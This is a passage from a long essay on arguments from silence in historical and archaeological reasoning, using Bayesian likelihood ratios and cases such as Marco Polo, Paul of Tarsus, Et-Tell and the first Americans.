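From these they derive that $F$ lowers the probability of $H$, so long as there are two numbers, both of which I think possible, such that the larger makes $H$ strictly more probable and my failure strictly less likely. (The preprint prints these last two inequalities the wrong way round, but the assumptions leave no doubt about what they mean.)

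Finding no good arguments for $H$ is stronger evidence against it when the search was more likely to find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I think it equally likely that there are no good arguments for $H$ and that there are three. $H$ has a probability of 20% if there are none and 80% if there are three, so I begin at 50%. I then search thoroughly, in a way that would miss all three arguments only one time in ten, and find nothing. The probability that there are no good arguments rises to about 91%, and the probability of $H$ falls to about 25%. If I had only glanced around, and would have missed all three nine times in ten, the probability of $H$ would have fallen only to about 48%.

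The fourth assumption can fail. Let $H$ be the claim that a government is running a secret programme and destroying the evidence for it. Even if I knew how many good arguments for $H$ exist, I would be more likely to have found none if $H$ were true, because officials would be hiding them. The missing arguments are then weaker evidence against $H$ than the model implies, and may be no evidence at all.

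Eva and Hartmann say the most pressing criticism of this reasoning is that it can be used against both a claim and its denial. A person who has found no good argument that God exists may also have found no good argument that God does not exist. They accept that this severely restricts the argument, since someone who considers only the missing arguments on one side is ignoring relevant evidence. They allow an exception where only one side could be expected to have arguments. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought this was true of claims that something exists. He held that nobody refutes green goblins with a separate proof, and that the lack of any good reason to believe in them is the case against them. Eva and Hartmann call this asymmetry controversial when applied to God.

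The asymmetry doesn't have to be total, though. Suppose that if a large unknown animal lived in a certain lake, there would be a 0.8 probability that someone had found a good argument for its existence by now. If it didn't live there, there would be a 0.3 probability that someone had found a good argument ruling it out. Suppose also that no good argument ever supports the wrong side. The probability of finding no good argument either way is then 0.2 if the animal exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, so this outcome is 3.5 times as likely if the animal doesn't exist. The missing argument for the animal is more surprising than the missing argument against it. If both probabilities of finding an argument were 0.8, the two absences would cancel out. People who reason from missing arguments therefore have to compare how hard each side's arguments would be to find, which they rarely do.

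### Whether anyone can supply the numbers

All these calculations began with invented figures, and some critics doubt that anyone could replace them with real ones. In a passage that Milstead quotes, Lange says that for unique events it may be impossible to determine even whether the probability that a historian would know of a report is favourable or unfavourable.

Duncan makes a similar objection about Paul of Tarsus, calling the probability that Paul would have mentioned the events of Jesus's life "unquantifiable". He doesn't think softening the premise to "probably would have mentioned" helps. He thinks only an expert who knows how reliable such evidence has been in the past can judge it, and only qualitatively.

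Yet Duncan's argument concludes that it is *probable* that Paul knew little about Jesus's life. "Probable" means more likely than not, which is already a rough number. If we began by thinking it four times as likely that Paul knew the stories as that he didn't, his silence would need a likelihood ratio above 4 to justify that conclusion. If we began at even odds, any ratio above 1 would be enough. An expert who declines to give figures still needs the silence to be strong enough, and makes it harder for other people to check whether it is.

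Milstead replies to Lange that historians can use ranges. A historian who can't put a single figure on a probability can often give the highest and lowest figures he would take seriously, and see what follows from each. Lange partly conceded this by leaving historians to rely on their hunches. Milstead estimates ranges for a more complicated case, which needs six probabilities instead of three because one ancient author is reporting on another.

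Suppose, in a simpler case, that a historian puts the chance that an author noticed an event at 0.8 to 0.95, and the chance that he then recorded it at 0.5 to 0.9. The document survives almost complete, so the chance that we would still have the record is 0.95 to 1. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.38 and multiplying the highest gives about 0.86, for likelihood ratios of about 1.6 and 6.9. Starting from even odds, the probability that the event did not happen is then between 62% and 87%. These rough ranges are enough for the historian to conclude that the event probably did not happen, but that the silence is far from conclusive.

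If other evidence had made the event three times as likely as not, the same range would run from 35% to 70%, and the silence would not settle whether the event probably happened. The exercise would still show where more research would help. Most of the spread comes from the probability of recording, so arguing further about whether the author heard the news would help little.

Historians can also find evidence for these figures. The entry on arguments from silence in an online dictionary of argumentation from ICAR, a French research laboratory, gives the example of a historian asking whether a terrible flood struck the fictional country of Syldavia. If the chroniclers regularly mention less important events, their silence about a great flood is stronger evidence that none occurred. A historian could also count how many floods known from other evidence, such as layers of silt, appear in the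 chronicles. The count would be biased if the floods that left other traces were mostly large, because chroniclers were more likely to mention large floods. Lange's problem also remains for an event such as a virgin birth.

Wallach describes a related difficulty raised by the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that evidence is more objective the less its likelihood ratio depends on background assumptions on which scientists may disagree. To judge how telling a missing fossil is, palaeontologists have to assume where the species might have lived and how often its members fossilised, and their assumptions may differ. Strevens concludes that absence is not usually objective evidence, and so does not belong in scientific reasoning even if it properly affects what an individual believes.

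Using ranges of figures partly answers this. If a silence still has a ratio of 5 when a sceptic chooses every figure from the range he finds credible, he has to accept it as evidence. If it is strong evidence only on its defender's figures, it may reasonably persuade the defender but gives the sceptic little reason to change his mind. Where Lange's worry is justified and nobody can say how likely a mention was, the range for that probability runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The proof still shows which way the silence shifts the odds, but the historian cannot defend any figure to someone who started from a different guess.

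## The sceptical view: written sources are too incomplete

Sceptics think historians are nearly always in that position, because so little of the past was written down and so little of the writing has survived. David Henige, an American historian of Africa, made the case in *Historical Evidence and Argument* (2005) by listing what has to happen before anyone today can read about an event. As Wallach quotes him, someone has to witness the event and record it, the record has to last, and later people have to find it and understand it. Henige thought an enormous amount of evidence was lost along the way. Much of it could never realistically turn up, and he called arguments that rest on its absence "fatally weak".

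McGrew's three questions cover the same ground, but Henige separates finding a record from understanding it. If each of his five steps is 90% likely, the chance that we would know of the event is about 59%, and silence raises the probability that it didn't happen from 50% to only about 71%. If each step is 80% likely, silence raises that probability to only about 60%. Dividing the chain into more steps doesn't in itself weaken the argument, since each smaller step should be more likely. But a historian who forgets a step in effect treats it as certain.

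Wallach cites the philosopher Adrian Currie, who argues that traces of the past become fewer and harder to connect with their causes as they age. Silence about the ninth century should therefore usually be weaker evidence than silence about the nineteenth.

Even histories that survive can omit important facts. Isaac Taylor, a nineteenth-century writer reprinted in Historical Apologetics' *The argument from silence*, pointed to ancient historians who pass over facts that they must have known and that were directly relevant to their narratives. We know some of these facts only from inscriptions, coins, statues or buildings. A writer may also never have heard of an event. Garraghan notes, in a passage reprinted by Scriptural Mormonism, that even people in high positions with access to every source of news could long remain unaware of major events.

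According to Vridar's *the positive value of a negative case in historical enquiry* (2015), Henige favoured a scepticism in which a historian often doubts but seldom denies, and suspends judgment because later evidence may change what is known. He did not conclude that historians should believe whatever the sources fail to contradict. He also allowed that an argument from silence, though risky, can sometimes help show what happened.

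### Fischer and Bissa: silence as no evidence

Fischer (1970) goes further than Henige. In *Historians' Fallacies*, he describes a "fallacy of the negative proof", which a historian commits by declaring that there is no evidence that X is the case and then affirming or assuming that it is not. Fischer applies this even to a historian who has examined every relevant scrap in every remote archive, since that historian still has only an absence of evidence. In his view, the only correct procedure is to find affirmative evidence that X is false, which is often difficult but has never, in his experience, been impossible.

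Fischer's main example is a 1966 book by Mary and Oscar Handlin on the Massachusetts constitution of 1780. The Handlins reported finding no meaningful correlation between a town's social conditions and the attitudes it expressed in its response to the draft. But other historians had found that towns with many Baptists opposed state support for the Congregational church. Fischer says the Handlins should have calculated the correlation between, for instance, the number of Baptist churches in a town and its votes on the religious clauses. A low correlation would have been positive evidence that religion made little difference.

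Fischer is right about the Handlins, but his remedy undermines his rule. The "affirmative evidence" he asks for, a low correlation, is also a failure to find something. It differs from the Handlins' remark because the calculation would probably have revealed a pattern if there had been one, whereas an impression from reading the returns might not have. The knowledge and mention conditions are meant to ensure that a historian's search of a chronicle is similarly likely to find what it is looking for, if it exists.

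Fischer's position also conflicts with the rule that if finding a mention would raise a historian's confidence in a claim, finding none must lower it. He partly concedes this when he says that a historian who has searched every archive may know "in their bones" that the claim is false.

Fischer applies the rule again to a conversation between Woodrow Wilson and the journalist Frank Cobb. The night before asking Congress to declare war in 1917, Wilson supposedly told Cobb that war would destroy tolerance and free speech at home. Jerold Auerbach argued in 1967 that Wilson probably never said it, partly because there was no evidence that Cobb had visited the White House that night. Fischer counts this argument as another negative proof. He also offers the better reply that Wilson expressed similar fears to others, including his navy secretary, Josephus Daniels.

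Still, presidents' callers tend to leave traces, so the lack of any trace of Cobb on 1 April was some evidence that he didn't come that night. In 1985 Arthur Link, the editor of Wilson's papers, argued that the conversation did take place, but on 19 March. If Link is right, the silence was evidence that the date was wrong, and Auerbach was mistaken to treat it as evidence that the conversation never happened.

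Fischer presents Auerbach's essay chiefly as an example of another mistake, the "fallacy of the possible proof", which is attacking a claim by showing merely that it could be false. Sceptics about silence can easily commit it. Fischer insists that a historian has to estimate probabilities on both sides. By that standard, a sceptic who answers an argument from silence by saying that the record *might* have perished also has to say how likely that was.

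Errietta Bissa (2009) is blunter than Fischer, writing in *Governmental Intervention in Foreign Trade in Archaic and Classical Greece* that "arguments from silence are not valid". Her subject may help to explain why. According to the abstract of her thesis of the same title, she set out to use evidence about gold, silver, timber and grain to overturn the orthodox view that Greek states seldom intervened in trade. The sources for Greek trade are thin, and anyone who defends the orthodox view on the grounds that they seldom mention intervention is arguing from silence.

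If Bissa means "valid" in the logical sense, she is right about most real arguments from silence, because their premises are only probable. But the same is true of nearly every inference historians make, including those from what a source does mention. If she means that silence is never evidence, she faces the same difficulty as Fischer. Her remark is most plausible as a judgment about her own field, where historians can rarely say that surviving texts would have mentioned a grain law or a timber monopoly.

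### Who called these arguments "quite weak"

Sceptics often cite *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, a reference work on the theory of knowledge, for the remark that arguments from silence are "as a rule, quite weak". A post by the seminary SES and the blog 7 Day Adventurer (2024) both wrongly credit the remark to the volume's editors, Sven Bernecker and Duncan Pritchard. It appears on pages 64 and 65, in the chapter *Evidence* (pages 58 to 67), and the library record lists Timothy McGrew (2011) as the chapter's only author. A biographical note at the Bodleian, Oxford's university library, also lists the chapter among his publications.

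So the sentence is an early statement of the view that McGrew supported with his three probabilities in 2014. It does not support Fischer and Bissa, because a weak argument still changes the odds a little and "as a rule" allows exceptions.

The SES post does not maintain this distinction. It says that even good arguments from silence are always weak and inconclusive, but then gives an example that isn't weak. A trusted mechanic inspects a used car and mentions no engine trouble. The post calls his silence good evidence that the engine is sound, because we would expect a good mechanic to find a fault and he would have no reason to hide it.

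Whether silence is weak evidence or no evidence affects what a historian should do next. If it is no evidence, then after one chronicle fails to mention a battle, the only reason to read a second is that it might mention the battle. If it is weak evidence, the second is worth reading even if it turns out to be silent too, and a historian whose other evidence is evenly balanced may reasonably lean towards doubting the battle because of a silence.

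### The cases that sceptics cite

Not every supposed silence is real. Historical Apologetics' *The Argument from Silence* includes a passage asking whether we should doubt that Milton, Jeremy Taylor, Bacon or Shakespeare existed, on the grounds that these contemporaries never allude to one another. But Milton wrote a poem praising Shakespeare, which appeared in the Second Folio of 1632, and he quotes Bacon in *Areopagitica*. The example is wrong, but it is still true that nobody should doubt a well-attested person's existence because contemporaries don't mention him. That point does not cover cases where positive evidence is lacking, which is where historians most need the argument from silence.

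One of McGrew's examples is Pliny the Younger, who watched the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE from Misenum, across the Bay of Naples. Years later he described it in two letters to the historian Tacitus without naming Pompeii or Herculaneum. This case meets the knowledge condition about as clearly as any can. It fails the mention condition because in the first letter Pliny was answering Tacitus's question about how his uncle died, which was at Stabiae while trying to rescue people by ship, and the second letter is about Pliny's own escape. Pliny also remarks that writing a letter is different from writing history. He does say that the disaster overwhelmed whole cities and their peoples, so he is silent only about the cities' names.

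Whether silence about Magna Carta counts as evidence depends on what a historian is trying to infer. Krishnaji Chitnis, in a handbook on historical research, observes that later historians praised the charter of 1215 as a great national document, while writers of the time recorded nothing about its greatness. To them it was one feudal document among several. Their silence is not evidence against the charter's later importance, because the knowledge condition fails: nobody in 1215 could have known that it would matter for centuries, especially after the pope annulled it within about ten weeks. But the silence is decent evidence that people at the time did not think it a great national document, as Chitnis concludes. The case shows the danger of judging by modern ideas of importance, and it is also a successful argument from silence about opinions.

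The Chinese case is a stronger objection to arguments from silence. In 1103 the Buddhist monk Changlu Zongze compiled a code of rules for Chan (in Japanese, Zen) monasteries. A contemporary wrote a preface to a collection of Zongze's writings and did not mention the code. Zongze's biographies do not mention it either, nor do the Chan histories known as the lamp records or the texts of the Pure Land school, which exalt him. A historian with only these sources might well have concluded that he never wrote one. But a copy of the code survives, and in it he names himself as the author.

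Here the mention condition failed in several sources at once, most likely because of their subject matter. Lamp records trace the line of teachers and retell their encounters with pupils, and Pure Land writers cared about Zongze's devotion, so neither had much reason to list his administrative work. Subject matter explains the omission in the preface less easily, since someone introducing a man's collected writings might be expected to mention a major one. Perhaps the writer saw the code as a working manual rather than literature.

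The scholar Yifa uses Zongze's case to defend an older code that tradition credits to the Chan master Baizhang, who died in 814. No copy of that code survives, and the writers closest to Baizhang do not mention it. Zongze's code certainly existed, so his case suggests how often sources of this kind mention a real code. The comparison greatly weakens the argument against Baizhang's code, but it is not evidence that Baizhang wrote one.

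Sidon, a Phoenician port in what is now Lebanon, illustrates the later steps in Henige's chain. Historians had drawn conclusions about the kind of commerce that made the city rich under Persian rule, partly from the texts' relative silence about roads. Pierre Briant, a historian of the Persian Empire, points out that a customs record from Egypt, dating from the reign of Xerxes in the fifth century BCE, undermined this reasoning. It lists ships that officials registered and taxed.

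The survival condition failed here because a scribe had washed the customs account off its papyrus and reused the sheets for the story of Ahiqar, a legendary sage. Excavators found the scroll on the island of Elephantine in the early twentieth century, but no full edition of the erased account appeared until 1993. Historians had the record for more than eighty years and could not use it, so Henige was right to separate finding a source from understanding it. Offices that taxed ships must have kept many such accounts, and this one survived because its papyrus was reused.

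Phil Magness, an economic historian, complains that an alarming number of scholars respond to finds like this by ignoring or belittling the new document and repeating the old argument. That is a fault in the scholars, but it is also a practical reason to describe the search behind any argument from silence, so that everyone can see when a new find has made the argument out of date.

### Marco Polo

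Marco Polo, a Venetian merchant's son, claimed to have spent some seventeen years in the China of Kublai Khan in the late thirteenth century. Frances Wood, then head of the Chinese collections at the British Library, argued in *Did Marco Polo Go to China?* (1995) that he probably never got there, though most historians disagree. She relied on several silences: his book does not mention the Great Wall, tea, chopsticks or foot-binding, and no known Chinese document of the period names him. Wood thought nobody could live in the country for so long and leave such things out of a book about it.

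The replies to Wood show that the omissions she cites from Polo's book fail as evidence for different reasons. The Ming dynasty, which came to power in 1368, long after Polo had left, built most of the stone and brick Great Wall that tourists visit. Older earthworks existed in his day, but the Mongols ruled on both sides of them and had no reason to maintain them. Odoric of Pordenone, a friar who visited China in the 1320s, did not mention a wall either. So Polo would not have seen a remarkable wall, and the knowledge condition is not met.

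Foot-binding is less clear. Stephen Haw's *Marco Polo's China* (2006) argues that the practice was not yet common even among the Chinese, and was almost unknown among the Mongols, with whom Polo mostly lived. Odoric did mention it, however, so a foreigner could hear of it. One Latin manuscript of Polo's book also describes the very short steps that young women in northern China took. The original is lost and the surviving manuscripts differ a good deal, so a historian who says Polo never mentioned something has to specify which version.

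Tea is the best of Wood's examples, because Polo could hardly have avoided it. But the example is weak on the mention condition, since other medieval European travellers also left tea out, and a drink may have seemed too trivial to men who were describing palaces and paper money. The Chinese records would name Polo only if he was as important as he claimed, so their silence is better evidence that he exaggerated his rank than that he never went to China.

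Wood's argument has another problem. The silences support her account only if they are more probable on it than on the usual one. She suggested that Polo got his information from others, perhaps from Persian guidebooks. But an Arabic account of China from 851 already described tea, and a man collecting wonders at second hand had good reason to include the famous ones. If the omissions are nearly as surprising in a fraud as in a traveller, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however surprising they are.

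The positive evidence counts for more. Polo names three envoys whom the Mongol ruler of Persia had sent to Kublai, and says he left China with them. In 1941 the historian Yang Zhijiu published a Chinese administrative order of 1290 that names the same three men. Hans Ulrich Vogel, in *Marco Polo Was in China* (2013), found that Polo's details about paper money, salt production and tax revenue agree closely with Chinese sources and go beyond what other foreign writers knew. It is hard to see how someone who never reached China would have known all this.

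### Why the cases give no error rate

Sceptics chose these cases because the inference failed in them or because people disputed it, so they cannot show how often it fails. Wallach's examples from palaeontology illustrate the problem. Coelacanths, a group of ancient fishes, disappear from the fossil record 66 million years ago, and scientists thought them extinct until living ones turned up in the twentieth century. Pterodactyls also disappear from the fossil record, and nobody doubts that they are extinct. The coelacanth became famous because it was a surprise, and a list of such surprises would leave out every creature that disappeared from the record and really had died out.

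Even an honest list of the cases that later discoveries have settled would overrepresent failures. Suppose historians have argued from silence 200 times and were right 180 times, and that documents later turn up for a fifth of the things they wrongly denied. Four of the 20 mistakes would then be known. Hardly any of the 180 successes would ever be confirmed, because something that never existed leaves no documents to find. The list would show four failures and almost no successes, even though the method was right nine times in ten.

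It is unclear whether anyone has measured a real error rate. Lange (1966) left historians to rely on their hunches, and Milstead (2018) resorted to ranges. Both would have found a measured rate very useful, so their not citing one is some evidence that they knew of none. It is weaker evidence that none exists, especially now, because someone could have measured one since they wrote.

Astronomers can calculate which solar eclipses were visible from a given monastery, and a historian could count how many of them appear in its annals. The count would show how often the annalists left out a striking event that certainly took place, but it would not show much about how often they left out a lawsuit or a change of abbot.

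How often an argument from silence is wrong depends both on how often the source omits events and on how likely the events were in the first place. Suppose annals leave out 40% of the events of some kind and never invent any. If half the events that historians ask about happened, an argument from the annals' silence will be wrong about 29% of the time. If nine in ten happened, because historians mostly ask about events for which they already have good evidence, it will be wrong about 78% of the time. A single error rate for arguments from silence would therefore be of little use to a historian, who needs to know how often similar sources omit similar events and how likely the event was given the other evidence.

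## The permissive view: silence is a reasonable default where the search was good

Historians often lack both of those figures but still have to make claims about the past. Brooks, who studies early China, thinks they should infer that a thing did not exist if no document mentions it. He calls this "the correct default inference from silence" and denies that it is a fallacy.

The default is provisional, since a single new document that mentions the thing overturns it. Until one turns up, the case for non-existence grows as more documents are found that don't mention the thing, and it is stronger when documents of that type were likely to mention it.

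Brooks's example is a puzzle about swords. Chinese texts of the Warring States period (roughly the fifth to third centuries BCE) led scholars to presume that swords were already common in the preceding period. Early in the twentieth century, excavators had recovered few metal objects of any kind, so the shortage of swords could have been bad luck. By late in the century they had recovered many more, including plenty of the types they already knew, but still not the expected swords. David Keightley raised the problem in a 1976 article, and scholars began to doubt the texts. The missing swords are significant because the other objects show that metalwork from that period survives and that excavators find it.

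Brooks is less careful when he turns to numbers. If a friend tosses a coin seven times and gets seven heads, he writes, it is 99% certain that something is wrong. A fair coin gives seven heads only one time in 128, or less than 1%. But that is the probability of seven heads if the coin is fair, and Brooks treats it as the probability that the coin is fair given seven heads. If only one friend in a thousand carries a two-headed coin, seven heads raise the probability of cheating to about 11%. A historian makes the same mistake by counting silent documents without asking how likely the thing they don't mention was to begin with.

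The starting probability also explains why the default works as well as it does. Most of the sects, battles and books that someone could imagine for ancient China never existed, so disbelief is reasonable when a scholar proposes one without evidence, even if the silence barely changes the odds. But it would be absurd to apply the default to something every society has. The philosophical texts of the Warring States period give no details of ordinary people's daily lives, because the elite wrote and preserved those texts, and Brooks doesn't infer that ordinary people had no daily lives. He treats such cases as exceptions, but a historian who has checked for all the exceptions has already mostly tested the mention condition.

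Brooks usefully suggests that a silence is stronger evidence when the source shows what was done instead. In the chapters of the *Analects* that he considers earliest, Confucius never cites the classical texts. Those chapters are short, so the absence could be chance. But they also show Confucius teaching in another way, by having his followers reflect on maxims and on the good and bad behaviour of people around them. Brooks thinks this makes the argument from silence nearly decisive. It certainly helps, because it shows that the chapters describe how Confucius taught, which is where the classics would have come up. But "nearly decisive" is too strong, since a teacher can use two methods, and not every scholar accepts Brooks's dating of the chapters.

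One of Brooks's own cases shows how the default can fail. The Gospel of Luke draws on the Gospel of Mark but, he points out, omits the two passages that present Jesus's death as an atonement for others. He concludes that Luke knew the doctrine and did not want it in the tradition. If only Luke's writings had survived, he says, we would not know that the doctrine had existed, and a historian who followed the default would have wrongly denied its existence.

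### Whether an expert's word is enough

Duncan relies on the expert's authority for Paul of Tarsus as he does for Holmes's dog. He at first concludes only that Paul *possibly* did not know much about Jesus's life, even with the premise that Paul would have mentioned its major events. The final version concludes that Paul *probably* did not know much, and the only other change is that the speaker now gives this as his professional opinion.

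Duncan also writes a speech for a rival expert, who thinks Paul probably knew much of the gospel material and had one or more reasons to leave it out. Duncan observes that the rival has to offer several possible versions of Paul, while someone arguing from silence has to offer only one. He calls the argument from silence a "minimal hypothesis", a phrase he takes from another scholar, because it assumes no more than the evidence at hand.

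Having several explanations for Paul's silence makes it less surprising, though, because their probabilities add up. Suppose Paul knew the stories, and there was a 20% chance that he would omit them as too familiar, a 20% chance as less important than his revelation, and a 10% chance as unhelpful. His silence would then be 50% likely even if he knew them, so the likelihood ratio of silence can be at most 2. The argument from silence also goes beyond the evidence at hand by assuming that Paul would have mentioned what he knew.

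A reader who trusts both experts equally can't use their authority to decide between them and has to look at Paul's habits. Some of the evidence favours Duncan. Paul cites Jesus when he gives instructions about divorce, so he was willing to use such material. Yet when he describes his quarrel with Peter at Antioch, he doesn't mention Peter's failure on the night of Jesus's arrest, though doing so would have helped his case. He also never cites John the Baptist's endorsement of Jesus.

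Other evidence suggests that Paul mentioned such things only when a dispute called for them. He describes Jesus's last meal only in a letter to the Corinthians, because they were behaving badly at their common meals, and in it he says he had already taught them about it. If they had behaved better, Paul's surviving letters might contain no account of the meal, and someone could now argue that he had never heard of it. Duncan asks why Paul listed the appearances of the risen Jesus, and the reason is probably similar, since some Corinthians were denying that the dead rise. So two traditions that Paul knew and taught appear in his letters largely because of arguments in a single town. That makes it easier to believe that he knew others that never came up, so his silence is weaker evidence than Duncan's final version requires.

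An expert's word can replace an estimate of how likely a source was to mention an event if others have been able to check the expert's past verdicts. Suppose an archivist has looked at a hundred events missing from a ledger and said the clerk would have entered each one if it had happened, and other records later proved her right about ninety. A stranger could rely on her next verdict without knowing how she reaches it. Duncan asks for something like this when he says the expert should know how reliable similar evidence has been in the long run. But no scholar of Paul has such a record, because nobody has ever found out what Paul knew and left unsaid. Archaeologists are in a better position because they can check their verdicts by digging again.

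### Wallach's defence of archaeologists

Wallach noticed that archaeologists routinely give missing finds the same standing as actual ones, while most other scientists distrust this kind of reasoning. He concludes that archaeologists are usually justified in reasoning this way when the question is whether people lived at a certain place in a certain period.

He gives two reasons, both about physical remains. First, people produce a great many durable objects and throw most of them away. He cites an estimate that stone-tool makers produced between 10 and 100 tools per person per year, each with a scatter of waste flakes, and a survey in the central Sahara found an average of 75 artefacts per square metre. Settled villagers leave even more in a smaller area. Second, stone, bone, pottery and metal usually survive, and even mud-brick walls often do, so much less is lost than Henige described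 for written records.

Broken pots also differ from written sources because a villager who throws one away doesn't consider whether later generations ought to know about it. Most of the reasons on Brooks's list for leaving something out of a text, such as embarrassment, taboo or political danger, don't affect how many broken pots end up in a rubbish pit.

Wallach turned this into a formula by adapting a model from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. Sober concluded that failing to find a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they have no common ancestor, but usually very weak evidence, because fossils are rare and hard to find. Wallach replaced the fossil with a human artefact, and common ancestry with people having lived at a site for at least a generation.

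In the model, let $\alpha$ be the chance that the archaeologists detect a trace of the period if the site contains one. Let $q$ be the chance that the site contains a stray trace if nobody lived there at the time, perhaps because erosion or later digging moved a piece of pottery. Wallach initially assumes that an inhabited site always contains a trace. He also assumes, as Sober did, that a trace is equally easy to detect however it got there.

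If people lived at the site, a trace exists, and the archaeologists find nothing only if they miss it:

$$P(\text{no find} \mid \text{inhabited}) = 1-\alpha$$

If nobody lived there, they find nothing either because there is no stray trace or because there is one and they miss it:

$$P(\text{no find} \mid \text{uninhabited}) = (1-q) + q(1-\alpha) = 1-\alpha q$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio of silence:

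$$R = \frac{1-\alpha q}{1-\alpha}$$

The table shows how the ratio changes with the quality of the search when $q$ is 0.1. Wallach uses the first three detection rates, and the last is an invented figure for an unusually thorough excavation.

| Search | Chance of detecting a trace (α) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the site was uninhabited, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a rare fossil or similar trace | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
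| Walking over the surface once | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Systematic excavation | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| Excavation that misses one trace in twenty | 0.95 | 18 | 0.95 |

Walking over a field and seeing nothing hardly changes the odds that people once lived there, and a standard work on archaeological survey warns against concluding from such a walk that nobody did. Excavating the same field and finding nothing is a good reason to think nobody lived there, though not proof. It is stronger evidence than the walk only because excavation has a higher detection rate.

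The assumption that an inhabited site always contains a trace is reasonable for kitchen pottery but not for rare objects. If $p$ is the chance that an inhabited site contains the object archaeologists are looking for, the denominator becomes $1-\alpha p$. For an excavation with $\alpha = 0.8$, the ratio drops from 4.6 to about 1.5 if only half of inhabited sites contain the object. Failing to find a royal seal is therefore much weaker evidence that a site was uninhabited than failing to find any cooking pots.

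### When a few finds count as none

Archaeologists sometimes say a site was empty even though they found a sherd or two from the period. Wallach defends this with an example in which stray traces are common, with $q$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.8. Finding nothing then favours an uninhabited site by a ratio of 3, while finding something favours an inhabited one by only 2. He thinks this explains why archaeologists often treat a very small number of finds as an absence.

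That doesn't quite follow. The ratio of 3 applies only to archaeologists who found nothing. Those who found a sherd should use the other ratio, which still favours habitation. To justify ignoring the sherd, they have to consider how many sherds an inhabited site would have produced. Suppose excavating a real village would normally yield hundreds of sherds of the period, and would yield just one only one time in a thousand, while an uninhabited site would yield a single stray sherd 8% of the time. A single sherd is then 80 times as probable if nobody lived there. The archaeologists' practice is sound because so many other sherds are missing. Wallach recognises that his simple formula cannot handle such counts.

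This matters at Et-Tell, a mound in the West Bank that scholars generally identify as the biblical city of Ai. In the Book of Joshua, the Israelites capture and burn Ai. Judith Marquet-Krause excavated the mound in the early 1930s and reported remains from before the Middle Bronze Age and after the Late Bronze Age, but almost nothing from the centuries between, when the conquest would have taken place. Many scholars concluded that the events in Joshua never happened. Marquet-Krause did mention a few sherds that might be Middle Bronze, and another archaeologist reported one from the Late Bronze Age. As they excavated more material, archaeologists decided that these sherds were strays.

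About thirty years later Joseph Callaway excavated more of the site and confirmed the gap. He also dug at several other possible locations for Ai and found that none was inhabited in the relevant period. Defenders of the story suggested that erosion or later building had removed every trace, but most archaeologists found this unconvincing because there was no other evidence of such complete removal. The excavations are strong evidence that no city stood on the mound at the time. The conclusion about Joshua is a little less secure because it also depends on Et-Tell being Ai, which is why Callaway's work at the other locations matters.

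Archaeologists have applied the same reasoning to camel bones in the Araba valley, south of the Dead Sea. The Book of Genesis gives Abraham camels, but archaeologists had found no bones or pictures of domesticated camels from the Bronze Age in the region. William Albright, who generally defended the Bible's historical accuracy, accepted that the camels were an anachronism. In 2013 Lidar Sapir-Hen and Erez Ben-Yosef reported that camel bones appear in large numbers in the valley only from the last third of the tenth century BCE, much later than any usual date for Abraham. They did not think a single fragment from a lower layer changed this, because wild camels had lived in the deserts and a stray bone was fairly likely.

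This is good evidence about when people in the valley began to use camels in large numbers, but weaker evidence about a single family of herders. Wallach warns that nomads are very hard to detect, because they carry little and don't stay anywhere long. In southern Africa, archaeologists have searched for the camps of Khoe herders in areas where written reports place them and have found none. If Abraham's servant set out with ten camels, as Genesis 24 relates, nobody should expect to find their bones. The argument for an anachronism is still reasonable, but it also assumes that a family would not have had camels long before its neighbours did.

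### Local absences and the first Americans

Wallach lists other questions that missing finds cannot settle. Papyrus and other organic materials usually rot, so their absence means little. Beliefs may leave no objects behind. Early Christians believed in an afterlife but often buried their dead without grave goods. Archaeologists can also agree that something is missing but disagree about what follows. Israel Finkelstein noticed that certain layers from the time of the pharaoh Ramses III contain no locally made Philistine pottery, and inferred that the Philistines arrived about half a century later than scholars had thought. Amihai Mazar replied that the Philistines might already have been living nearby as a separate community. The missing pottery is about equally probable on either account, so it does little to decide between them.

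A more general danger is to infer from many empty sites that a whole continent was empty. For years most archaeologists believed that people first reached the Americas around 13,500 years ago and brought the Clovis culture, known for its distinctive spear points. One of their main reasons was that site after site contained nothing older. Later finds have strongly challenged this belief, including human footprints at White Sands, New Mexico, which the researchers who studied them date to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago. Wallach also cites a claim that people were in California 130,000 years ago, but this remains very controversial.

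The archaeologists could have correctly identified every empty site they dug and still been wrong to conclude that nobody lived in the Americas before Clovis. Suppose small groups did live there earlier and left traces at one in fifty of the places where archaeologists later dug. Thirty excavations, each certain to detect any traces present, would still all come up empty about 55% of the time. Together they would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 against earlier settlement. The strength of the evidence about the whole continent therefore depends mostly on how likely the archaeologists were to dig in the right places.

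Generalising works better when the claim is about something widespread. Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa concluded that early humans in Europe did not regularly use fire until 300,000 to 400,000 years ago, because many well-preserved caves with older remains contain no convincing trace of it. Regular use should have left traces in a good number of those caves. A few people who lit an occasional fire could have escaped notice, as a few early Americans did, but that would not contradict a claim about regular use.

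Some written records come close to the conditions archaeologists enjoy. Wallach thinks silence in an intact archive, especially one of routine office records, can be decent evidence. A tax clerk writes down everyone who pays, whether or not he finds them interesting, so McGrew's pessimism about historical texts applies less to a complete set of tax rolls than to a chronicle.

### When investigators disagree about the detection rate

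The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence goes back at least to 1895, when a geologist credited it to his colleague Dugald Bell. According to *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2025), Bell himself argued from absence two years later. Some geologists thought the sea had once covered land where glaciers seemed to have left boulders. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces in countless places, and those traces were missing. Like Wallach, he accepted an absence as evidence where he had good reason to expect a find.

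Investigators may disagree about how much to expect, however. Suppose one archaeologist thinks a dig had an 80% chance of detecting a trace and another thinks it had a 20% chance. With $q$ at 0.1, the empty trench gives the first a ratio of 4.6 against habitation and the second a ratio of 1.2. If the dig had found something, this disagreement wouldn't have affected the result. The ratio in favour of habitation would be $\alpha/(\alpha q)$, and since $\alpha$ cancels out, both would get 10.

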